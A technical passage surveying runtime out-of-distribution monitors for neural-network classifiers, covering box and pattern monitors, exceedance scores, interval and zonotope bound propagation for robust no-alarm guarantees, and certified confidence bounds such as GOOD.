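Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka call their region a sound over-approximation, which means that it contains everything recorded in training and possibly more. Let R be the region, x_1, …, x_n the training inputs used to build it, and φ(x) the feature vector that the network produces for an input x. Every φ(x_i) lies in R, and the monitor raises an alarm only if φ(x) lies outside R. An alarm on x therefore implies that φ(x) ≠ φ(x_i) for every i.

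This conclusion is certain and requires no assumption about future inputs. Cheng and colleagues argue that this makes the monitor easier to certify for driving, where real conditions are likely to differ from the test data and undermine any statistical claim.

If the monitor keeps a separate region for each class, an alarm supports a slightly weaker conclusion, that no correctly classified training example of the predicted class produced those features. A training image that the network misclassifies can set off an alarm, because the monitor never stored its features under the predicted class.

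New features are also very common for a box monitor, because activations are real numbers and almost every new input, familiar or not, has a feature vector that never occurred in training. The alarm on v is sound in the sense that v is new, although v is nearly identical to a. Henzinger and colleagues prove the stronger result that an input raising an alarm does not belong to the predicted class. But their proof requires the boxes to have converged, meaning that no further input of a known class would enlarge them, and nobody can verify this from a finite dataset.

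Soundness doesn't limit how many OOD inputs the monitor misses. If R is the whole feature space, the monitor is sound but never raises an alarm. Enlarging R always preserves soundness, and it can only lower the detection rate.

### Empty corners

Two corners of the box in the small network, (1, 1) and (3, 1), are the features of a and b. No training point has features near the other two corners, (1, 2) and (3, 2). The input w = (1.5, −0.5) has the features (1, 2), so the box monitor does not flag it, although it flags v, which is almost a training input. The features of w are at a distance of 1 from the closest training feature vector, farther than those of u, and both distance scores would flag w at the earlier thresholds.

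*Prioritizing Corners in OoD Detectors via Symbolic String Manipulation* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2022) defines a corner as a part of the box where every feature lies within a small margin of its minimum or maximum. A box with d features therefore has 2^d corners. A corner is supported if at least one training example falls in it. With 40 neurons, there are about 1.1 trillion corners, and the 60,000 training images of the digit dataset MNIST can support at most one in 18 million of them.

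There are too many corners to test, so Cheng, Wu and colleagues look for the ones farthest from the training data. They encode each feature as a short bit string, such as 000 near its minimum, 111 near its maximum and 001 or 011 in between. They store the training examples' strings in one decision diagram and the corners' strings in another, then subtract the first from the second to find the unsupported corners. Next they expand the set of training strings by a chosen Hamming distance, as in the pattern monitor, and subtract again. With two features and a distance of 1, a training example at 011000 eliminates the corner 111000. The corner 000111 remains if every training string differs from it in at least two bits.

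For the digit network, they drew 10 feature vectors from each of 1,000 unsupported corners and fed them directly into the layers after the monitored one. The network gave high softmax confidence to samples from many of the corners, including corners more than three bits from all the training data. The monitor would also accept these vectors, although no training example resembles them.

The proposed repair retrains only the later layers, so that they give all ten digits equal confidence on the sampled vectors. This lowered the confidence on those vectors to about 10%, while test accuracy stayed at 98.8%. The monitored features don't change, so the box remains valid. But the box monitor still accepts the corners, so catching them requires a second check on the softmax confidence.

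It is less clear how often real images reach these corners. In the small network, every point in the box corresponds to some input, but in a large one many combinations of extreme activations may be impossible. Cheng, Wu and colleagues used optimisation to try to alter images so that their features fell in a chosen corner. This worked for some images, including a 1 that the network then classified as a 4, but was harder when the margin was small. They note that only formal verification could show that no image reaches a given corner.

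### How many unfamiliar inputs boxes detect

Henzinger and colleagues tested their boxes by training networks on some of the classes in a dataset and treating the others as unfamiliar. They used images of digits, clothing and German traffic signs, as well as CIFAR-10 photographs, and varied the number of known classes from two upwards. They counted an alarm as correct whenever the network's prediction was wrong, even if the image belonged to a familiar class. A cut-off on the softmax confidence performed poorly when the network knew few classes. On the digits, monitoring several layers helped most in these same cases.

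To imitate converged boxes, Henzinger and colleagues also built boxes that included the test images of the known classes. This necessarily removed the false alarms, but often barely reduced the number of unfamiliar images detected. More training data may therefore reduce false alarms with little loss of detection. The traffic signs had fewer than 1,000 training images per class, which was too few for the boxes to converge, so the researchers used a coarser clustering and widened the boxes by 10%.

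Boxes were much faster to check than patterns. Checking 10,000 images of digits took 2 seconds with a box monitor on four layers and 17 seconds with a pattern monitor on a single layer of 40 neurons. On a layer of 84 neurons, the pattern monitor ran out of memory at 8 GB. Building the boxes took 8 seconds, plus about 159 seconds for clustering, while building the pattern monitor took 48 seconds.

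They also tried octagons, which add limits on the sums and differences of each pair of features. In the small network, an octagon would exclude both empty corners, because h1 + h2 never exceeds 4 in training and h1 − h2 is never negative. But the number of limits grows with the square of the number of neurons. On the digits, octagons on one layer took 121 seconds, and they detected less and raised more false alarms than boxes on four layers.

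A later comparison was much less favourable to boxes. Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues (2024) present *Monitizer*, a tool that tunes and compares 19 monitors. They left the box monitor out of their AUROC ranking because it has no single threshold to vary. In a separate test on a digit network, they compared the box monitor with a Gaussian variant of it and with Energy and ODIN, two scores based on the network's outputs. They tuned all four by random search to detect CIFAR-10 photographs while accepting at least 70% of familiar digits.

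| Monitor | False alarms on digits | CIFAR-10 photographs detected | Japanese characters detected | Inverted digits detected | Noisy digits detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 9% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 9% |
| Energy | 3% | 17% | 31% | 0% | 8% |
| ODIN | 17% | 2% | 15% | 0% | 19% |
| Gaussian | 29% | 99% | 91% | 100% | 29% |

The box monitor flagged 9% of the familiar digits but none of the photographs. Flagging 9% of inputs at random would have detected more photographs. The tuning is probably partly to blame, since the random search selected a box monitor that failed completely at its assigned task. Azeem and colleagues take the results as a sign that each monitor needs proper optimisation. When they tuned the monitors to detect Japanese characters instead, the box monitor did better than the other three on noisy and distorted digits, except inverted ones.

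Their box monitor ran out of memory on a CIFAR-10 network. Henzinger and colleagues had run box monitors on CIFAR-10 on a laptop, so the cause may be the implementation or the choice of network rather than the method.

### From membership to a graded score

A plain box raises the same alarm whether an input is slightly out of range in one feature or far out of range in fifty. The Gaussian monitor counts the features that are out of range. For each neuron, it allows values within about two standard deviations of the mean, a range that covers 95% of a Gaussian distribution. If 100 neurons varied independently, all of them would be in range for only 0.6% of familiar inputs, so the monitor raises an alarm only when the share of neurons out of range exceeds a threshold.

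In *Runtime Monitoring for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Object Detection Neural Networks* (2022), Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues adapt this monitor to a network that locates several objects in a street scene. They use one set of ranges for all classes, because a single image can contain objects from many classes, and choose the threshold with conformal p-values from 100 held-out images. These ranges deliberately exclude some training values, so the monitor can flag a training image and is no longer sound.

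In *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) keep the min-max boxes and derive two scores from them. The exceedance count is the number of features outside the box, and the exceedance distance adds up how far outside they are. If the predicted class has several boxes, each score is its smallest value over those boxes. In the small network, u and v both have an exceedance count of 1, but their exceedance distances are 0.15 and 0.1, so a distance threshold of 0.12 flags only u.

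These scores remain sound for any threshold of zero or more, because every stored training example lies in a box of its class and scores 0. But w and all other points in an empty corner also score 0, and only tighter boxes can raise their scores.

To get tighter boxes, Yahiaoui and colleagues use one set of features for clustering and another for the boxes. In a convolutional network, each channel applies one filter at every position in the image. They record each channel's minimum, its maximum and the fraction of positions where it is positive. The boxes use all three and the last hidden layer, with everything except the fractions normalised by its length. The clustering uses only the fractions. It merges groups based on the distance between their two most distant members, which keeps the clusters compact. The number of clusters is the square root of the number of training images in the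 class, so a class with 5,000 images gets 70 boxes.

A third score, for cases where the network is unsure of the class, is the average exceedance over all classes, weighted by their softmax probabilities. This score can lose soundness because a training example that scores 0 for its own class may score above 0 for other classes.

The table gives AUROCs for convolutional networks. The "far" OOD sets contain quite different images, such as textures, and the "near" sets contain new classes that resemble the known ones. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

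| Training data | OOD sets | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbour | Exceedance count | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | far | 0.897 | 0.930 | 0.945 | 0.945 |
| CIFAR-10 | near | 0.842 | 0.906 | 0.907 | 0.907 |
| CIFAR-100 | far | 0.694 | 0.824 | 0.880 | 0.887 |
| CIFAR-100 | near | 0.587 | 0.802 | 0.775 | 0.800 |
| ImageNet-200 | far | 0.747 | 0.932 | 0.915 | 0.948 |
| ImageNet-200 | near | 0.619 | 0.816 | 0.799 | 0.836 |
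| ImageNet | far | 0.743 | 0.902 | 0.918 | 0.951 |
| ImageNet | near | 0.554 | 0.711 | 0.755 | 0.786 |

The weighted count does better than both distance scores in every row except near OOD sets on CIFAR-100, where it roughly equals the nearest-neighbour score. The plain count is less consistent, and some of the weighted count's advantage may come from the softmax probabilities. SCALE, which rescales activations before scoring the outputs, scored higher still on ImageNet, at 0.965 on far sets and 0.814 on near ones.

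The comparison with the Mahalanobis score is also somewhat unfair, because Yahiaoui and colleagues normalise most of their features, while the original Mahalanobis score uses unnormalised ones. The weighted count averages about 0.885 over the five ImageNet OOD sets, within 0.015 of Kim and Yoon's results for Mahalanobis++ and MahaVar on the same type of network. Gaps this small mean little, because the two papers' averages for the nearest-neighbour score differ by 0.02.

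Monitoring more layers improved the detection of far OOD images but not always of near ones. Compared with monitoring only the last hidden layer, a version with four convolutional layers raised the far AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.925 to 0.955 but lowered the near AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 0.796 to 0.762. Yahiaoui and colleagues attribute the drop to early layers, which respond to simple patterns such as edges and colours. Near OOD images share these patterns with the training data, so the extra features add noise without helping to separate the two.

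## Can a monitor be proved silent on inputs close to its training data?

In 2020 Cheng showed how to build box and pattern monitors that provably never raise an alarm on an input within a chosen distance of a training input. For each training input, his method computes the range of values each monitored neuron can take when the input changes by up to that distance. It then builds the region of accepted activations from those ranges instead of from single activations. This makes the region larger, so the monitor may miss more unfamiliar inputs. The guarantee also doesn't cover many familiar inputs, because a new image of an ordinary scene usually differs from every training image by more than the chosen distance.

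### Building a box from ranges

For a box monitor, the construction has three steps:

1. Choose a perturbation budget ε in the ℓ∞ norm.
2. For each training input x and each monitored neuron j, compute bounds l_j(x) and u_j(x) such that l_j(x) ≤ φ_j(x′) ≤ u_j(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.
3. Let L_j be the smallest of the lower bounds l_j(x) over all training inputs, and U_j the largest of the upper bounds u_j(x).

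At run time, the monitor checks these limits exactly as an ordinary box monitor does, so all the extra work happens before deployment.

Trying many small changes to an input would not be enough for step 2, because the trials can miss the worst case. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham et al., 2018) shows a handwritten 8 that a network still classified correctly after a strong attack with 200 steps and ten random restarts. An exhaustive search then found a change within the same size limit that made the network classify it as a 2.

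Computing the exact ranges is usually too slow. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2025) notes that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Practical methods therefore compute ranges that may be too wide but are never too narrow. The guarantee still holds when the ranges are too wide, but the region is larger than necessary.

Cheng used interval bound propagation, the cheapest of these methods. It describes the possible values of a layer by their midpoints μ and half-widths r. A layer that computes Wz + b turns these into

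μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W| r

where |W| is the matrix W with every weight replaced by its absolute value. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so the method simply applies it to both ends of each interval. According to Gowal and colleagues, the whole calculation costs about as much as running the network twice.

In the small network with ε = 0.1, input a has midpoint (1, 0) and half-widths (0.1, 0.1). All weights are 1 or −1, so each neuron's half-width is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. The half-widths are the same for b and c.

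| Training input | Range of h1 | Range of h2 |
|---|---|---|
| a | [0.8, 1.2] | [0.8, 1.2] |
| b | [2.8, 3.2] | [0.8, 1.2] |
| c | [1.8, 2.2] | [1.8, 2.2] |
| Box around all three | [0.8, 3.2] | [0.8, 2.2] |

The ordinary box was [1, 3] × [1, 2], so v was flagged because its features, (1.1, 0.9), lie outside it. The new box must contain those features because v is only 0.1 from a. But it also contains the features of u, (2.35, 0.85), and u is 0.4 from the nearest training input, four times the budget.

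Widening the ordinary box by 0.2 on every side would have given the same result. In a larger network, each neuron may need a different margin, and the calculation finds a sufficient one for each.

A monitor with one box per training input would accept v and flag u, because the features of u lie in none of the three boxes. Storing all these boxes takes a lot of memory for a large dataset. Clusters like those Henzinger and colleagues use are a compromise, and the construction also works with them if each cluster's box encloses the ranges of all its members.

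### The lemma and its proof

Cheng's lemma is that if the monitor raises an alarm on an input x′, no training input lies within ε of x′. He gives only a one-sentence reason, but the full argument is by contradiction. Suppose some training input x lies within ε of x′. Step 2 gives l_j(x) ≤ φ_j(x′) ≤ u_j(x) for every monitored neuron j, and step 3 gives L_j ≤ l_j(x) and u_j(x) ≤ U_j. Every monitored activation of x′ is therefore inside the box, so the monitor stays silent, which contradicts the alarm.

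The argument holds regardless of the data's distribution or the network's quality, but it depends on exact arithmetic, and computers round. PyRAT, the verification tool that Lemesle and colleagues describe, allows for this by rounding every bound in the pessimistic direction, but it can do so only on CPUs, not on faster GPUs.

The proof also relies on using one region for all inputs. If each class has its own region, a change within the budget can alter the prediction, and the monitor then checks a region that was not built to contain the changed input. For example, if h1 and h2 are class scores, they tie at input a, and moving x2 by 0.1 makes one class or the other win, depending on the direction. If the monitor stored the range of a under only one class, it could raise an alarm on an input 0.1 away. With separate regions, the guarantee also needs a proof that the predicted class stays the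 same for every change within the budget.

Cheng also allows the perturbation to begin at a hidden layer p. The budget then limits the change in each activation of layer p, and an alarm implies that no training input has activations at that layer within ε of those of the current input. The bounds are tighter because they pass through fewer layers, but the guarantee no longer covers a fixed amount of change in the pixels. For example, if (0, 3) were a training input, a guarantee starting from its features would cover (1, 2) for any ε, because the two inputs have the same features even though both of their values differ by 1. If the network is very sensitive to its input, a tiny change in the pixels could move the activations of layer p by more than ε and so fall outside the guarantee.

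### "Don't care" bits and finer intervals

An on-off pattern monitor needs a rule for any neuron j whose range [l_j(x), u_j(x)] straddles its threshold c_j. Cheng stores a 1 if l_j(x) > c_j, a 0 if u_j(x) ≤ c_j, and otherwise a "don't care" bit, which allows either value. The lemma still holds, because any input within the budget produces a pattern that agrees with the stored one on every fixed bit.

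A training input with m "don't care" bits admits 2^m patterns. If 20 of 40 neurons straddle their thresholds, a single image admits about a million patterns. The decision diagram stores them easily by leaving out the tests on those neurons, but the monitor can lose most of its ability to detect out-of-distribution inputs because it accepts so many patterns.

With thresholds of 0, both neurons of the small network stay on for all three training inputs under any perturbation within the budget, so the monitor still accepts only the pattern 11. With thresholds of 2, both bits become "don't care" for input c, because both neurons' values can range from 1.8 to 2.2. Input c alone then makes the monitor accept all four patterns, so it never raises an alarm. Without the perturbation, the same thresholds would have given only the patterns 00 and 10.

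Cheng suggests a neuron's average activation as a possible threshold. In the small network the averages are 2 and 1.33. With these thresholds the monitor also admits all four patterns, although no single training input now contributes more than two. An average tends to lie in the middle of the data, so a range can easily straddle it.

Using more bits per neuron can help. With two bits, three thresholds divide a neuron's values into four intervals, coded 00, 01, 10 and 11 from lowest to highest. The monitor stores every interval that the range [l_j(x), u_j(x)] touches and accepts all combinations of these intervals across the neurons. The small network has 16 possible combinations. The result depends on where the thresholds lie.

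| Thresholds for both neurons | Combinations accepted | v | u | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 | 3 of 16 | silent | alarm | alarm |
| 1, 2, 3 | 10 of 16 | silent | silent | alarm |

With the first set of thresholds, no training range crosses a threshold. The monitor accepts v, as the lemma requires, but flags both u and the empty-corner input w, which the box accepts. With the second set, every training range crosses a threshold, and the monitor accepts u. If there are gaps between the training ranges, an engineer can therefore place the thresholds in them and have the guarantee with little loss of detection.

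The finer code makes it harder to add a tolerance. Cheng and colleagues point out in their 2023 tutorial that the Hamming distance between two codes no longer has a clear physical meaning. For example, the neighbouring intervals 01 and 10 differ in two bits, while 00 and 10, which are not neighbours, differ in one.

### Why interval bounds become loose

Interval bound propagation records a range for each neuron but not how the neurons' values depend on each other. Lemesle and colleagues illustrate this with x − x, where x is between −1 and 1. The answer is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the two copies of x as independent and returns [−2, 2].

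The first layer of the small network doesn't have this problem, since each neuron's range is exact. Suppose a second layer has a neuron that computes h1 + h2. Near input a both first-layer neurons are on, so the sum equals (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1, which lies in [1.8, 2.2] when ε = 0.1. Interval bound propagation adds [0.8, 1.2] to [0.8, 1.2] and gets [1.6, 2.4], which is twice as wide. h1 reaches 1.2 only when x2 is 0.1, and h2 only when x2 is −0.1, so they can't both reach 1.2 at once, but the intervals don't record how h1 and h2 depend on x2.

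The interval bound's excess grows with depth. Suppose ten layers in a row use the weights of the small network, with biases large enough to keep every neuron on. An input change of 0.1 can then move a neuron in the last layer by at most 3.2, but the interval bound is 102.4. A box built from such bounds might accept nearly every input.

Gowal and colleagues made interval bounds much tighter by including them in the training objective. On MNIST with ε = 0.1, the interval bounds left 2.92% of test images without a proof of correct classification, compared with 2.23% for a slow method that is close to exact. These proofs concern the predicted class, but a monitor would use the same kind of bounds. On harder data, this training reduces accuracy. On a version of ImageNet reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, the network misclassified 84% of unaltered images, compared with 49% after ordinary training. An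 engineer who wants to monitor an accurate classifier is unlikely to accept that loss, so better bounds for existing networks matter more.

### Zonotopes and star sets

A zonotope keeps track of how neurons move together. It writes every activation as a centre plus a weighted sum of shared symbols e1, e2, …, each of which can take any value from −1 to 1. Near input a, with ε = 0.1,

h1 = 1 + 0.1·e1 + 0.1·e2

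h2 = 1 + 0.1·e1 − 0.1·e2

The sum is 2 + 0.2·e1, because the e2 terms cancel. Its range is exactly [1.8, 2.2]. Linear layers add no error to a zonotope.

ReLU does add error when a neuron is unstable, meaning that it can be either on or off within the budget. Suppose the value z before the ReLU lies between l < 0 and u > 0. Lemesle and colleagues replace ReLU(z) by

λz + β/2 + (β/2)·e_new, with λ = u/(u − l) and β = −ul/(u − l)

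This describes a sloping band that contains the graph of the ReLU between l and u. Each unstable neuron adds a symbol, and *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) tracks symbols in the same way.

A star set adds linear inequalities on the symbols, which can cut the band down to a triangle with the sides y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y ≤ λz + β. *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020) applies this approximation to images. An exact version instead splits the set into one part where the neuron is on and another where it is off, so k unstable neurons can produce 2^k sets.

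If we increase the budget around a to 1, both x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 range from −1 to 3, so both neurons are unstable.

| Method | Range of h2 | Range of h1 + h2 |
|---|---|---|
| True range | [0, 3] | [0, 4] |
| Intervals | [0, 3] | [0, 6] |
| Zonotope | [−0.75, 3] | [0, 4.5] |
| Star set, approximate | [0, 3] | [0, 4.5] |
| Star set, exact | [0, 3] | [0, 4] |

For h2 alone, the zonotope gives a looser bound than plain intervals, because it allows negative values that a ReLU can never produce. PyRAT therefore runs intervals alongside the zonotope and uses the tighter of the two bounds. The exact star set needs three pieces here, because the two neurons cannot both be off.

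These gains require more memory and computation. A zonotope for a 32 by 32 colour image starts with 3,072 symbols, one per input value, so a layer of 10,000 neurons needs about 30 million coefficients, whereas intervals need 20,000 numbers. PyRAT can merge symbols to save time, which widens the bounds but keeps them valid.

Passing a star set through a linear layer takes little computation because only the centre and the directions change while the inequalities stay the same, as *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) explains. *NNV* (2020), a paper on a tool of that name, gives this as one reason star sets are faster than general polyhedra. However, finding a neuron's tightest range requires solving two optimisation problems, one for each end. For 40 monitored neurons and 60,000 training images, that is 4.8 million problems.

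*A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) reports that on ACAS Xu, a set of small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, exact star sets were on average almost 19 times faster than Reluplex, an earlier exact solver. The approximate version was about 118 times faster than Reluplex. Those networks have only five inputs, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much computation camera images would need. Cheng names zonotopes and star sets as options for his construction, but his implementation used intervals.

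### The race-track test

On the race track, Cheng monitored a network that computed a vehicle's waypoints from camera images. The best ordinary monitor raised false alarms on 0.62% of images taken under normal conditions. It flagged staged scenes absent from the training data, including darkness, a construction site and ice on the track, at a substantially higher rate, but Cheng doesn't give the figure. The robust version reduced the false-alarm rate to 0.125%, while the detection rate stayed "roughly the same". At ten frames a second, the robust monitor would raise a false alarm every 80 seconds on average, compared with every 16 seconds for the ordinary one.

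It is hard to judge how much the guarantee contributed. Cheng's paper does not state the budget, the layer where the perturbation starts, the monitored layer or the number of images. The two rates would fit a drop from five false alarms to one among 800 images, in which case the improvement rests on four images. The paper also does not report how many test images lay within the budget of a training image, so some or all of the avoided false alarms may have been on images that the lemma does not cover. The monitor can be silent on such images simply because the box is larger. A comparison with an ordinary box widened by a fixed margin would have helped to separate the effect of the guarantee from that of a larger box, but the paper does not include one.

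Some monitors in this test were nearly silent, and the one for the small network with thresholds of 2 was an extreme case. Cheng left open how to train networks that are easier to monitor.

The box monitor that Yahiaoui and colleagues published in 2026 computes its limits from recorded training values. In principle, Cheng's perturbation ranges could replace those values, so that an input within the budget would get an exceedance score of zero as long as its predicted class did not change. But this monitor divides most of its features by their length, and interval arithmetic can make the resulting ranges too wide. For example, a single positive feature divided by its length always equals 1, but if its range is [0.8, 1.2], interval arithmetic treats the feature and its length as independent and returns [0.67, 1.5].

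### How many new images the lemma covers

In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) measured the ℓ∞ distance between every two images of the same digit in MNIST. For every digit, even the closest pair was much farther apart than 0.05, the largest perturbation radius used in a 2021 competition for verification tools. They reported that neighbourhoods of that radius around the training images cover 0% of the test images.

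The ℓ∞ norm is largely responsible, because it depends only on the pixel that changes most. If a black stroke on a white background moves by one pixel, some pixels change from white to black, which is the largest change possible. Two nearly identical images of the digit 1 can therefore be almost as far apart as an all-black image and an all-white one.

Increasing the budget doesn't solve this. Geng and colleagues show a test image of a 1 that is more than 0.2 away from its closest training image. They also found an altered copy of that training image, within 0.2 of the original, that the network classifies as an 8. A budget large enough to reach the test image would also require the monitor to stay silent on the altered copy, which should raise an alarm.

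Handwriting by different people may be an unfavourable case for the lemma. Frames from a camera that repeatedly circles one track are probably more alike, and a slight fall in daylight changes every pixel a little without moving any edges. Cheng designed his monitor for changes of this kind. But if the vehicle takes a bend a few centimetres farther out, every edge in the image shifts, and the lemma probably doesn't apply.

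The monitor may still be silent on a new image outside every budget, and it usually is if the box is large. This is an observed tendency, and only a test set can measure how often the monitor is silent on such images.

### Using the box to verify the rest of the network

A box monitor can also support a proof about the network's output. In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) studied a network developed by Audi that computes a car's next waypoint and orientation from camera images. They wanted to prove statements such as "if the road bends to the right, the network never suggests steering to the far left". This was difficult because nobody can write "the road bends to the right" as a formula over pixels, and a network with millions of neurons is too large to verify as a whole.

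Their solution analyses only the layers after the monitored one:

1. Train a small classifier h that reads the monitored features and recognises the condition, here a bend to the right.
2. Record a box R around the monitored features of all the training images.
3. Prove that R contains no feature vector z for which h(z) = 1 and the remaining layers produce an unsafe output.
4. At run time, check that the features of every image lie in R.

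Step 3 covers every vector in the box, including those that no image produces. If the monitor is silent and h has correctly recognised the bend, the output is safe. After an alarm, the proof no longer applies, and the vehicle needs another safeguard. The proof assumes that the features stay in the box, and the monitor checks that assumption, an approach called assume-guarantee reasoning.

Starting the proof from all possible images would avoid the assumption, but such a proof rarely succeeds. When Cheng and colleagues tried it, they always found counterexamples, such as images without any texture, that experts rejected as unrealistic.

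With training images from a stretch of the German A9 motorway, they proved that the network never suggests steering to the far left in a right-hand bend. They could not prove that it never suggests going straight on, and suspected that a limitation of the network itself was the reason. Step 1 failed for some conditions. For example, a classifier for traffic in the adjacent lanes was barely better than random guessing, probably because the later layers had discarded that information. If h misses some inputs that meet the condition, and these make up a share γ of all inputs, the guarantee holds only with probability 1 − γ.

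A larger box makes step 3 harder, because the proof has to cover more feature vectors. In the small network, suppose a later layer outputs the steering command y = h1 − h2 and any value above 2.2 is unsafe. On the ordinary box [1, 3] × [1, 2], y is at most 3 − 1 = 2, so the proof succeeds. On the box for ε = 0.1, y can reach 3.2 − 0.8 = 2.4, so the proof fails. A real input reaches this value, since (2, 1.2) has the features (3.2, 0.8), and the enlarged monitor accepts it. Every input within 0.1 of a training input has a y of at most 2.2, so the inputs that the lemma covers are all safe, and the proof fails because the box also admits other inputs.

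Cheng, Huang and colleagues had the same problem with the Audi network, where minimum and maximum values alone were often too coarse for a useful proof. In some cases they also recorded the smallest and largest difference between neighbouring neurons. In the small network, this means adding a limit on h1 − h2. A zonotope shows that the difference is at most 2.2 within the budget. With that limit, the proof succeeds, the monitor flags (2, 1.2), and the no-alarm guarantee still holds. Interval bounds would put the limit at 2.4 and the proof would still fail, so whether one monitor supports both guarantees can depend on how tight the bounds are.

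Geng and colleagues found a similar conflict between coverage and proof on MNIST. For each digit, they defined a pattern by fixing the neurons that are on, or off, in at least a share δ of its training images and leaving the others free. A lower δ fixes more neurons, so the pattern covers a smaller region of inputs. With δ = 0.99, the pattern for the digit 1 matched 84% of test images of a 1, and a solver proved that the network classifies every input with this pattern as a 1. With δ = 1, the pattern matched 99% of them, but the solver could rule out only two of the nine wrong digits, even when the inputs were restricted to those within 0.2 of one particular image.

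A monitor based on the smaller region would raise a false alarm on about one in six ordinary images of a 1. If it raised no alarm, the network would provably classify the image as a 1, but the classification could still be wrong.

An engineer can also start from the safety requirement and derive the assumption from it. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, did this for an autonomous aeroplane that relies on a vision network. They left the network out of the analysis and computed the weakest condition on its sequence of outputs that keeps the whole system safe. A run-time monitor then checks the network's outputs, rather than its features, against that condition, so it can stay silent on an unfamiliar image if the outputs are safe.

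## Can interval bounds prove that an unfamiliar input stays flagged?

Interval bounds can prove that a network's confidence stays low on every image within a small distance of an unfamiliar one. Researchers in Tübingen trained classifiers with such proofs between 2020 and 2022, and the later ones lost almost no accuracy. But an image is guaranteed to stay flagged only if the proven limit on its confidence is below the monitor's cut-off. With a cut-off that wrongly flags 5% of familiar images, the later classifiers' limits were low enough for almost none of the unfamiliar test images, and attacks got nearly all of those images past the monitor.

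### Low confidence far from the data

Hein and colleagues proved that a ReLU network's softmax confidence tends to 1 far from the training data, so a monitor that raises an alarm at low confidence fails there. In the small network, any cut-off high enough to flag 4u would also flag all three training inputs.

In 2020, Meinke and Hein proposed a fix called Certified Certain Uncertainty (CCU). It adds two density models to the classifier, one for familiar images and one for other images. Where the first density is far below the second, the output moves towards equal probability for every class. Suppose that familiar and unfamiliar inputs are equally common and follow Gaussians with the same centre and standard deviations of 1 and 2 respectively. The probability that an input is familiar is then 67% at the centre, 31% at a distance of 2 and 0.5% at a distance of 4. The narrower Gaussian fades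 faster, so with K classes the confidence tends to 1/K far from the data, regardless of the network's scores.

CCU's proof guarantees very little near the training data. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, explain that CCU's densities are mixtures of Gaussians, which are too simple to model complex images. CCU can limit the confidence around images of pure noise, but not around a photograph of an unknown animal. Bitterwolf and colleagues changed each value in their chimpanzee picture by at most 0.01 to fool a different network, and CCU also became overconfident on the altered picture.

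### Bounding the confidence around one image

Bitterwolf and colleagues call their own method GOOD, for Guaranteed Out-Of-distribution Detection. It limits the confidence over the whole ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around an image in three steps:

1. Compute an interval for every neuron in the last hidden layer, as for a no-alarm guarantee.
2. For each pair of classes k and l, compute an upper bound D_kl on the score of k minus the score of l.
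3. For each class k, compute 1 / (the sum over l of exp(−D_kl)). The largest of these values is the limit on the confidence.

The softmax probability of class k equals the expression in step 3 with the true score differences in place of D_kl. Replacing those differences with upper bounds can only increase the probability.

Step 2 subtracts the two classes' weights before applying the intervals. Suppose a neuron's value lies between 0 and 1, and two classes give it weights of 3 and 2. Bounding each score separately would allow a difference of up to 3. Subtracting the weights first leaves a weight of 1, so the difference is at most 1.

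In the small network with ε = 0.1, the score difference around u is at most 2.55 − 0.65 = 1.9, so the confidence is at most 87% (the true maximum is 85%). This proof is valid but useless for a monitor, because the training inputs a and c have a confidence of only 50%.

GOOD therefore trains the network to make the bound small on a large collection of OOD images. If D is the largest of the pairwise bounds for an image, the training penalty is log(D²/2 + 1). The logarithm is needed because D can start several orders of magnitude larger than the ordinary training loss. With D = 1,000, the penalty is only about 13. Bitterwolf and colleagues also increased ε and the weight of the penalty gradually, because training could otherwise fail completely.

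The OOD training images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web. GOOD100 enforces the bound on all the OOD images in each training batch, while GOOD80 enforces it on only the easiest 80%.

### Guaranteed and adversarial AUROC

For the worst-case AUROC, an attacker may first change each OOD image within the budget to make its confidence as high as possible. The result is the probability that a random familiar image still has a higher confidence than a random OOD image:

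P(c(X) > max c(Z′) over all Z′ with ‖Z′ − Z‖ ≤ ε)

Here c is the confidence, X is a familiar image and Z is an OOD image. The familiar image stays unaltered. Ties count as failures, so a network that gives every image the same confidence scores 0.

Nobody can compute this maximum exactly for a large network, so researchers report lower and upper bounds on the true AUROC. The guaranteed AUROC replaces the maximum with a proven upper bound on the confidence, so it is never too high. The adversarial AUROC uses the highest confidence that an attack found, so it is never too low. A value below 0.5 doesn't mean that the monitor is worse than chance, because the attacker changes only the OOD images. An ordinary network's adversarial AUROC is often close to 0.

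Testing with attacks alone can be very misleading. A network with low confidence on OOD images can have completely flat outputs around them, which gives a gradient-based attack no direction to follow. ATOM, a defence that trains on attacked OOD images, had a published adversarial AUROC close to 1 at a budget of 8/255, or 0.031. Meinke and colleagues attacked the released networks with several methods and many starting points, at a budget of only 0.01. The adversarial AUROC was 0.144 for the CIFAR-10 network tested on CIFAR-100 images, and 0.002 for the CIFAR-100 network tested on CIFAR-10 images.

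The table gives results for GOOD from 2020. SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers.

| Training data and method | Budget ε | Accuracy | OOD images | AUROC | Guaranteed AUROC | Adversarial AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, GOOD100 | 0.3 | 98.7% | clothing | 1.000 | 0.780 | 0.965 |
| MNIST, GOOD100 | 0.3 | 98.7% | letters | 0.990 | 0.033 | 0.538 |
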